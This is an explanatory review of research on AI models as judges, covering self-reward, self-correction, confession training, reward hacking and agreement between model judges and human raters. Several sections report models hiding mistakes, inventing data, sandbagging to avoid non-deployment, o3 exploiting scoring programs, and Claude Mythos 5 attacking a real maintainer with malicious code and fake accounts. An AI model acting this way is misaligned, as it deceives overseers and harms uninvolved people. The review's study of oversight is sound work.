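Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on answers the models themselves had approved. On school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. A single attempt became more likely to be right, but a large batch of attempts became less likely to contain any right answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have rejected right answers they rarely produced, and so settled on wrong ones. A shared mistake could survive self-reward in this way, though the experiment didn't follow particular mistakes from round to round.

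One set of models in the study gave their own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, so developers should use such scores to rank answers, not as absolute measures of quality. Combining checks also helped. Keeping only the answers that passed three different checks gave the largest Qwen model a gap of 3.7 points on mathematics, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

These experiments mostly used base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and results from instruction-trained models were noisier. The exact figures may not apply to current reasoning models, which often check their work before they answer, although longer reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned.

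### Correcting a wrong answer or abandoning a right one

Noticing a mistake is useful only if the model then corrects the answers that are wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review their answers to reasoning questions and try again, with no outside feedback. Accuracy generally fell. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. In the same year, Luo and colleagues introduced CriticBench, a benchmark for critiquing, and found that even the best models had particular trouble critiquing their own answers.

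Recent models still abandon right answers when someone challenges them. In *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models answered science questions, received feedback and then answered again. Qwen3-max, a large model from Alibaba, changed 7.0% of its biology answers from right to wrong and fewer from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.8%.

In this study, the researchers chose feedback at random from a set of templates instead of having the model or an expert write it. Some templates were statements that the model was wrong, some were requests to check the answer, and some were expressions of agreement. None contained any information about the science, and because the choice was random, the tone gave no clue to whether the answer was right, so the model had to decide for itself whether its answer needed changing.

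Rewarding only the second answer is a poor way to train this judgement. Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right at first. If it ignores all criticism, it finishes with seven right answers. If it gives in too easily, it may correct two wrong answers and spoil two right ones, and it again finishes with seven. A reward for the final answer can't distinguish the two models. ReCrit's reward depends on both answers:

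| First answer | Second answer | Reward for final answer only | ReCrit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1.0 |

The model that ignores criticism now scores 7 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1, or 3.9. The one that changes its answers too readily when criticised scores 2.9, because its two corrections only offset the two right answers it made wrong. The penalty for staying wrong is small because the model may be unable to find the right answer, and a large penalty would encourage it to change answers blindly.

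The scheme rewards a model more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times, so the model could increase its reward by making mistakes on purpose. ReCrit weakens this incentive by concentrating the training update on the second answer.

Average accuracy after feedback on tests in chemistry, biology and earth science rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. Models trained on the final answer alone improved little between their first and second answers. Training by imitation tended to make models correct more wrong answers but also spoil more right ones.

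Xu and colleagues found that part of the gain came from a final step, in which ReCrit passes the finished exchange to another model that reasons briefly about the candidate answers and picks one. That part of the gain isn't evidence of better judgement under criticism. The reward also came from answer keys, so ReCrit shows that developers can train a model to hold on to right answers in science, but not that the same training would work for a poem or a piece of advice.

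### Getting a model to admit a shortfall

A model that recognises a failure may still not report it. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents, which included models hiding mistakes and making up data. *When AI Starts to "Lie"* (Li Jia, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a model that couldn't find the data it needed, invented plausible historical values and hid this until someone asked directly. Another model wrote summaries for its own later use and added instructions to conceal mistakes from the user.

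In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two tests. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent made these omissions much less common, which suggests that the models could often have reported the problem.

OpenAI had already proposed a way to train for candour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. It is a report in three parts:

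1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions and goals that the answer should have met
2. an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
3. a list of doubts, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls

For answer B, the list of instructions would include using two sentences, writing for a six-year-old and giving the right cause. The analysis should say that B didn't keep to two sentences. The model might add that it was unsure whether the child would take the hide-and-seek literally.

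A separate judge scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the doubts are fully covered. This score affects only the training of the confession. If the model admits that it broke an instruction or cheated on a test, its answer keeps the reward it earned, and the honest admission is also rewarded. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the researchers trained confessions 25% of the time and used different examples for them than for ordinary answers.

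In self-rewarding training, by contrast, the model's judgement of an answer determines the answer's reward. If developers used confessions in the same way and penalised answers that the model reported as bad, training would reward the model for hiding its failures. Developers can therefore use confessions to find bad answers, but the confessions don't improve those answers.

### Why honesty might earn more reward

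Separating the two rewards means a model isn't penalised for admitting a failure, but it could still earn a high confession score by fooling the judge. OpenAI's researchers expect models to learn to confess honestly instead, because honesty is usually easier. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick that exploits a weakness in them has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average.

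For the confession, the choice is between admitting the trick and denying it. Suppose the judge would believe a denial 50% of the time. If the model can point to the line of code that cheats, the judge might accept the admission 90% of the time. Honesty then earns more, even though the judge is far from perfect. In general:

honesty earns more if P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

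The method depends on this assumption. It is plausible when the model knows what it did wrong and can show the evidence, because the judge then has to check only one specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. It also means the judge needs no answer key, so developers could train confessions on almost any task.

OpenAI tested the idea by training both outputs against a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was correct. The judge accepted false counts more and more often as training went on, so the answers seemed to improve while they got worse.

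The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge scored them, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. A judge can confirm that one particular sentence has the wrong number of words even if it can't reliably count the words in a whole letter. This is good evidence for the researchers' reasoning on a task where failures are this easy to point out.

### Missed and false confessions

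OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as making up facts, breaking instructions and cheating. On average, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If the model broke the rules in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unreported.

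*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests. The next table shows its results on five tests of hallucination, in which a model states something made up as fact. The four figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary doesn't explain the other 4.7%.

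| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not make anything up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

On these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false. A user who often sees false confessions may discard good answers or stop reading the confessions.

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. The remaining errors were therefore mostly failures of ability. A model that believes the shadow story will list "give the right cause" among its instructions and mark it as met, and training for honesty gives it no reason to do otherwise.

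Barak and colleagues compared a newer version of the model before and after confession training. Training made a difference mainly when the model had misbehaved. In those cases, its reports became more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an instruction, where before they had more often expressed uncertainty. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly right even before training.

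One test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, showed an apparent decline. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that mark. After training, it often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them. The researchers treat most of these as borderline cases. Still, a developer would most want to know the motive, and a report that lists instructions one by one can easily leave it out.

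Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. A monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though on some tests the confession helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions do work when a model writes no reasoning, but a model may answer a confession's questions honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

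A model might also have information about its own answer that an outside judge lacks, because it can draw on the internal states that produced the answer when it writes a confession. The researchers hadn't yet tested how much this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about other models' answers. If the two were equally accurate, self-critique would have no advantage over a critique from a similar model.

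### Failures that the judge would miss

Commenters on the post by Barak and colleagues questioned whether honesty would remain the easier choice. One gave the example of a model that has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains what it did, there is a 5% chance that the judge will misunderstand and mark the report as inaccurate. The model therefore earns more reward by hiding the tampering, because the judge accepts a false denial 99.9% of the time and a true admission only 95% of the time. The model could confess to a few trivial faults instead and still appear thorough.

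The underlying objection is that a clean report is harder to check than an admission. A judge can verify "I cheated on line 12" by looking at line 12, but to verify "this is fine" it has to check the entire answer, which is the hard task that confessions were supposed to avoid.

Another commenter argued that training may teach a model to write what a person would say after reading its answer, rather than to tell the truth about itself. The two accounts usually match, so both earn reward. They differ when the model has information about a problem that a reader would miss. A judge that also misses the problem would then reward the reader's version. This error would be consistent, so it wouldn't average out over many examples.

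In reply, the researchers said they were looking at giving the judge more computation than the model it judges, and at heavy penalties for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. They argued that a model which can't reliably predict what the judge will detect is safer admitting everything. Other commenters suggested planting subtle opportunities to cheat, so that the judge could be told in advance what an honest report should contain. CriticGPT's training used planted bugs in a similar way. Planting opportunities to cheat would work only if honesty about planted cheats carried over to real ones, and a capable model might learn to recognise the planted cases.

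The results for obvious failures still hold despite this criticism, but they don't show how the method would work on failures that neither people nor another model can find, which is where developers need it most. ML Safety Newsletter also warns that confessions could lose their value if developers used them to train bad behaviour away, because such training would favour both models that behave well and models that hide their misbehaviour.

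### Judging an action as wrong and doing it anyway

A model can judge accurately when asked and still act against that judgement. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, studied OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes cases in which o3 got impossibly high scores by exploiting the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. One task was to write fast code for a graphics processor. The model's code searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timer for the calculation.

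After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on a task, METR asked whether the plan fitted what the user intended, and the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. In cases like this, the model could evidently recognise the cheating, and it admitted it when asked. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so its judgement wasn't always reliable.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, where it still planned to cheat in most attempts. It did so in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. Such behaviour occurred in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks, but was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could see the full scoring program.

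METR suggests that the test tasks were more like the tasks on which developers train models to get high scores than like the conversations in which models learn to respect users' wishes. If so, o3 learned what users want in one setting and how to maximise a score in another. Its verdicts could then be good enough to use as a training reward that discourages cheating. But METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor catches may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It prefers to use the monitor's findings to fix the scoring program, and one reader of the confessions post suggested using confessions the same way.

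In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and the testers had turned off its safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

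During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known these people were real, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

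With about four such statements in the summary, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks, but it also wrote more often that it might be taking an alignment test, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary use.

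The models' reasoning partly explains this. They considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. A model has to make that judgement when asked directly, but it can carry on with a long task without making it. When Mythos 5 did consider the question, it often reached a convenient answer by bad logic. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

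Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training. Such reasoning can also mislead an outside judge. Anthropic had already noted this when it analysed a separate incident of its own involving Mythos 5. Its offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A judge that assessed the actions without seeing that reasoning might do better, much as Mythos 5 did when AISI's researchers asked it directly about the attack.

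## How closely do model verdicts match human judgments?

Developers who use a model's verdicts to reward a policy need to know how often those verdicts are right. For most requests, they can only compare the verdicts with the choices of human raters, who often disagree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and experts agreed on about 80% of MT-Bench pairs. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two raters comparing the same answers picked the same winner 72% of the time.

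When raters disagree, no judge can match all their labels, but a judge can still agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 84% of raters would prefer Moon answer A, which is correct, to B, the hide-and-seek story. Two random raters would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), while a judge that always picks A would agree with a random rater 84% of the time, only because it never sides with the minority. If raters instead agreed completely on 46% of pairs of answers and split evenly on the rest, two raters would still agree 73% of the time, but no judge could expect to do better than that.

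*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, uses a judge of this kind. The judge agreed with human raters' pass-or-fail labels 82.6% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 79.3% of the time. The raters saw the judge's evidence before labelling, which may have biased them towards its verdicts.

Several ratings of each answer give a more reliable standard than one. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, single grades had a reliability of 0.57 (1 is perfect), while a panel's average grade scored 0.80 on a related measure. But Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often have several valid interpretations. If developers combine the ratings into a single label, they may count a reasonable verdict as a mistake.

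### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Some matches would occur by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the human raters would match if each kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose each favours the first answer half the time, and they match on 85% of pairs. Random verdicts would match on 50%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70, which means that agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect.

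Raw agreement is most misleading when one label is much more common than the other. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as judges on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. Human judges rejected 5.5% of the pairs as faulty. The models matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, but approving every pair would score 94.5%. They caught 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person caught 47%.

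Kappa has the opposite weakness, as it can be low for a rare label even when raters nearly always agree. It therefore helps to know how often a judge accepts bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both rates for each item on a judge's checklist. Measuring them requires trusted labels to compare with the verdicts.

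### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

In the largest comparison of this kind, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 general-purpose models in March and April 2026. They turned off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those models might do better in normal use.

They used 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, and 2,981 from RewardBench. On the MT-Bench pairs, the experts could also call a tie. The table shows raw agreement for six of the judges, with kappa in brackets.

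| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) | 95.6% (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) | 94.3% (0.88) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.46) | 81.2% (0.61) | 94.0% (0.88) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.45) | 66.7% (0.31) | 88.3% (0.75) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) | 89.2% (0.77) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.41) | 64.5% (0.29) | 82.9% (0.62) |

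Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.51. Its raw agreement was 84.9%, almost the same as in the worked example above, where kappa was 0.70. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If the three labels (first answer, second answer and tie) were equally common, random verdicts would match only a third of the time, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

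The more likely reason is that the two measures cover different pairs. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people call 15 of 100 pairs ties and the judge never does. If the judge agrees with people on 72 of the other 85 pairs, raw agreement is 85% without the ties but 72% with them. With the ties included, chance agreement is 42.5%, so kappa is 0.51. RewardBench has no ties, and Gemini's kappa there is 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the simple calculation gives.

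The low kappas on MT-Bench therefore probably mean that model judges often pick a winner where people see no difference. They don't mean that most of the agreement was luck. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn distinctions that human preferences don't support.

A judge's rank on one test set is a poor guide to its rank on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three sets. One reason is that the judges' kappas range only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) had nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench they rose from 0.31 to 0.49 and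 then 0.61.

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same pairs. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992, but it had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. When given each pair in both orders, it favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of the same pattern.

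High consistency isn't surprising here, because the researchers had set the models to choose their most likely words every time. Consistency also doesn't make a judge useful, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. For most judges, swapping the order of the answers changed more verdicts on JudgeBench, the harder test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed fewer there, only about 2%.

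The difference in length between the answers had almost no effect on the verdict. The correlation between the two was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Norman and colleagues measured this on MT-Bench with a single prompt, and they warn that it may not hold for other prompts and tasks.

### Predicting preferences and recognising correct answers

The best judges were better at recognising correct answers than at predicting human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96% of JudgeBench pairs and matched people on 85% of MT-Bench pairs. Human disagreement probably explains much of this difference, since a judge can't agree with both experts when they choose different answers.

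Weaker judges showed the reverse pattern. Llama 3.3 70B matched people's preferences about as well as Gemini did, but it was right on only 66% of JudgeBench pairs, where guessing would score 50%. A judge can evidently learn what people like in a chat answer without being able to tell whether the answer is correct, and developers who test it only on preferences won't discover this. In the Moon example, it might favour short, warm explanations, as the raters did, and still miss the mistake about the Earth's shadow.

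Judging a legal answer means assessing both how well it is argued and whether it gets the law right. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, human raters agreed with one another about 80% of the time. The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the better answer in 86.9% of pairs. Given a reference answer as well, its accuracy rose to 91.8%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 80.5% to 88.7%.

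These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only pairs on which a human checker agreed with the automatic scoring, which would tend to remove doubtful cases. Even so, a small RM-R1 judge, which gets about 85% on RewardBench, scored only 68% here. Training on general preference data evidently doesn't carry over fully to a specialised field.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

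Developers care about a judge's accuracy mostly because it affects the models they train. RewardBench 2 (2025) was designed partly to make test scores more informative about that effect. In most of its tasks, a judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% rather than the 50% it would score with two. RewardBench 2 found that accuracy on the test was a good guide to how well a judge would choose among finished answers, but a weaker guide to reinforcement learning results, which also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.

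An overall measure of agreement can overstate how well a judge chooses, even among finished answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated moderately well with the reference labels (0.47), but when it picked one answer per prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

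A correlation with human scores across many prompts reflects both how well a judge predicts the typical score for each kind of prompt and how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers to simple factual questions usually deserve 9 out of 10 and poems usually deserve 5. A judge that gives every factual answer a 9 and every poem a 5 will correlate well with human scores overall, although it can't choose between two poems. Group-relative training, like choosing an answer, requires the judge to rank answers to the same prompt, because only differences between those answers affect the policy.

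A judge can be more useful than its poor average accuracy suggests, as the Meta-Rewarding judge was when it only had to pick the best and worst answers in a group. The most informative test therefore gives the judge the same task it will have in training, on answers from the policy it will train.

### Judging computer tasks and working websites

A judge can read a chat answer in full, but when a model operates a computer, the judge has to work out from a record whether the task was done. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 such records from websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges received the model's written reasoning, its actions and its last five screenshots.

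The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases, most of them runs that had divided the human labellers, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 52% for the average judge. About 70% of the hard cases were failures, so calling every run a failure would have matched the best judge's accuracy. But that rule would have missed every success, while Claude Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of both the successes and the failures.

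The judges were too lenient overall. They accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and two-thirds of all their errors were accepting unfinished tasks. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) found the same tendency in a judge that checked facts in meeting summaries. When two human raters agreed with each other but disagreed with the judge, the judge had been too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases.

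Sun and colleagues concluded that the judges were lenient because they relied on what the model had written about its own work. Removing this text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23% of verdicts, while choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. A model that confidently reports success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show otherwise.

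A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but there is no way to tell from a vote which judge to trust on a given run. Better judges are also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge the full set once, and reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts. Sun and colleagues therefore trained smaller judges on nearly 100,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed. The larger one was right 85.6% of the time on the full set and 62.7% on the hard cases, at a small fraction of the cost.

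Another remedy is to show the judge how a program behaves in use. A person would click around in a website or game, but most model judges only read its code. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a model operate websites and games written by models, for up to 30 steps each, and gave the judge a recording of what happened.

The judges' choices were compared with 6,858 votes by users who had tried two websites made for the same request. Given only the code, a Gemini 3 Flash judge matched 65.6% of the votes. This rose to 67.6% with a screenshot added, and to 69.1% with a recording as well. For a GPT-5.6 Luna judge, the recording made no clear difference. People's votes on websites depend partly on taste, so neither judge would have reached 100% however well it understood the programs.

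The effect was clearer when a judge had to decide whether a game met a specific requirement, such as letting the player stand on platforms. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Requirement in the game | Right verdicts from code alone | Right verdicts after trying the game |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Broken | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Average of the two | 77.0% | 81.6% |

Playing the game mainly helped the judge find faults, though the judge still missed 29% of them. It also improved self-critique. When GPT-5.6 Luna tried to repair broken games and checked its own work, it fixed 75.5% of the faults within five attempts if it could play the games, compared with 55.4% if it could only read the code. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol decided which repairs had worked, so these figures also depend on a model's verdicts.

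Chi and colleagues then trained a small model to build websites, using one of two scalar reward models based on human votes. One reward model received only the code, and the other received only a recording of somewhat random clicks and typing. The recording-based model was no better at predicting votes, but the policy trained with it wrote 36% less code than the other policy, and 11.5% of its websites failed to build or display, compared with 18.7% for the other. The websites were otherwise similar in quality. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore train noticeably different habits, probably because a policy can't raise its score with extra code that the reward model never receives.

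### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these scores directly shows whether a developer could use the judge in place of another human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for this. It needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test sets one person aside and compares that person and the judge with the remaining raters. Suppose three people grade the Moon answers out of ten. On answer B, Ann gives 4, Ben gives 3 and Cal gives 5, while the judge gives 5. When Ann is set aside, Ben and Cal average 4. Ann matches that average and the judge is one point away, so Ann wins on this item. After doing this for every item, the researcher tests whether the judge does at least as well as Ann, beyond what chance would explain, then repeats the process for Ben and for Cal. The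 judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. Researchers can allow the judge a small margin because it costs less than a human rater.

At least one model passed the test with some prompt on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams, applied the same test to its own judge, which combines several models. The judge beat all three legal experts on 50 answers, with no margin added in its favour.

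The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Website users may vote only once or twice, and a hired rater may stop after a few items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version that needs several labels per item but not the same raters throughout. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
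2. Measure how well the three labels agree across the sample.
3. Replace one label per item with the judge's verdict and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times with new samples.

The judge passes if its verdicts lower agreement by less than a set margin in about 95% of the samples. The margin is usually a tenth of the disagreement among humans. For example, if human agreement is 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.72 and the margin is 0.072. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

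Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned before giving a verdict, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but results depended heavily on the task. The models failed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed closely on its labels. Human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

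One dataset had known right answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. It contained photographs that people had sorted into ten categories with an average accuracy of 94%. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right.

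If people hardly agree with each other, replacing one of them with the judge makes little difference, and even random labels can pass the test. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which excludes several of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with most raters. If two out of three raters accept the shadow story, a judge that accepts it too will still do well.

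Agreement among several models can't replace human labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated how comprehensively models had analysed human rights cases. The judges agreed with one another far more than three human raters did (0.41 versus 0.09), but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The weak correlations show that the judges' consistency came from something other than a view they shared with the raters, though they don't prove the judges wrong, because the raters agreed so little that their average is an unreliable standard.

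A judge that can't replace people may still reduce the number of human labels needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends having people label a random sample of the answers, measuring how far the judge's scores differ from theirs, and using that difference to correct the judge's remaining scores. Developers should adjust the judge's prompt on separate data, or the sample will make the judge look better than it is. If the judge's correlation with human ratings is below about 0.45, the paper advises improving the judge or using the human labels alone. The method needs at least 15 labels, and preferably many more. Getting many more can be hard in specialised work. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes a company project with as few as 25 expert-labelled samples per model.

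Norman and colleagues suggest a minimum set of checks before anyone relies on a judge. Developers should report kappa alongside raw agreement, show the judge each pair in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use both a preference test and a correctness test. They should also repeat these checks in every language they will use the judge for. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), researchers often compare a judge with human raters only in English, where its reliability is least in doubt, and then use it in languages such as Yoruba or Nepali with no human check.

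## Do models favour their own answers?

A model acting as a judge can match human raters well on average and still rate its own answers higher than they deserve. This self-preference could compound when the model's verdicts are used as the reward in its own training. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher ratings.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and then choose between their own answer and a rival's. Experts have already decided which answer is better. When a model's own answer is worse, researchers repeat the comparison but replace that answer with another model's that is also worse than the rival's. The figures in the table are invented.

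| Judge | Own answer was better | Chose own answer | Chose own answer when it was worse | Chose the other model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Q | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| R | 20 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Only R shows self-preference, although it chose its own answers least often. It accepted its own bad answers four times as often as another model's. P chose its own answers most often, but they were better 80 times out of 100, so that rate is about right. When Q's own answer was worse, Q still chose it half the time, but it chose another model's worse answers just as often because it was guessing on questions it found hard.

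### Recognition, familiarity and shared beliefs

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng offered an early explanation in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024). In tests on news summaries, models could recognise their own writing, and those that recognised it better also favoured it more strongly. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that models favour their own answers because the text is familiar. They found that model judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, which is text a model can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so it could favour its own answers without recognising them.

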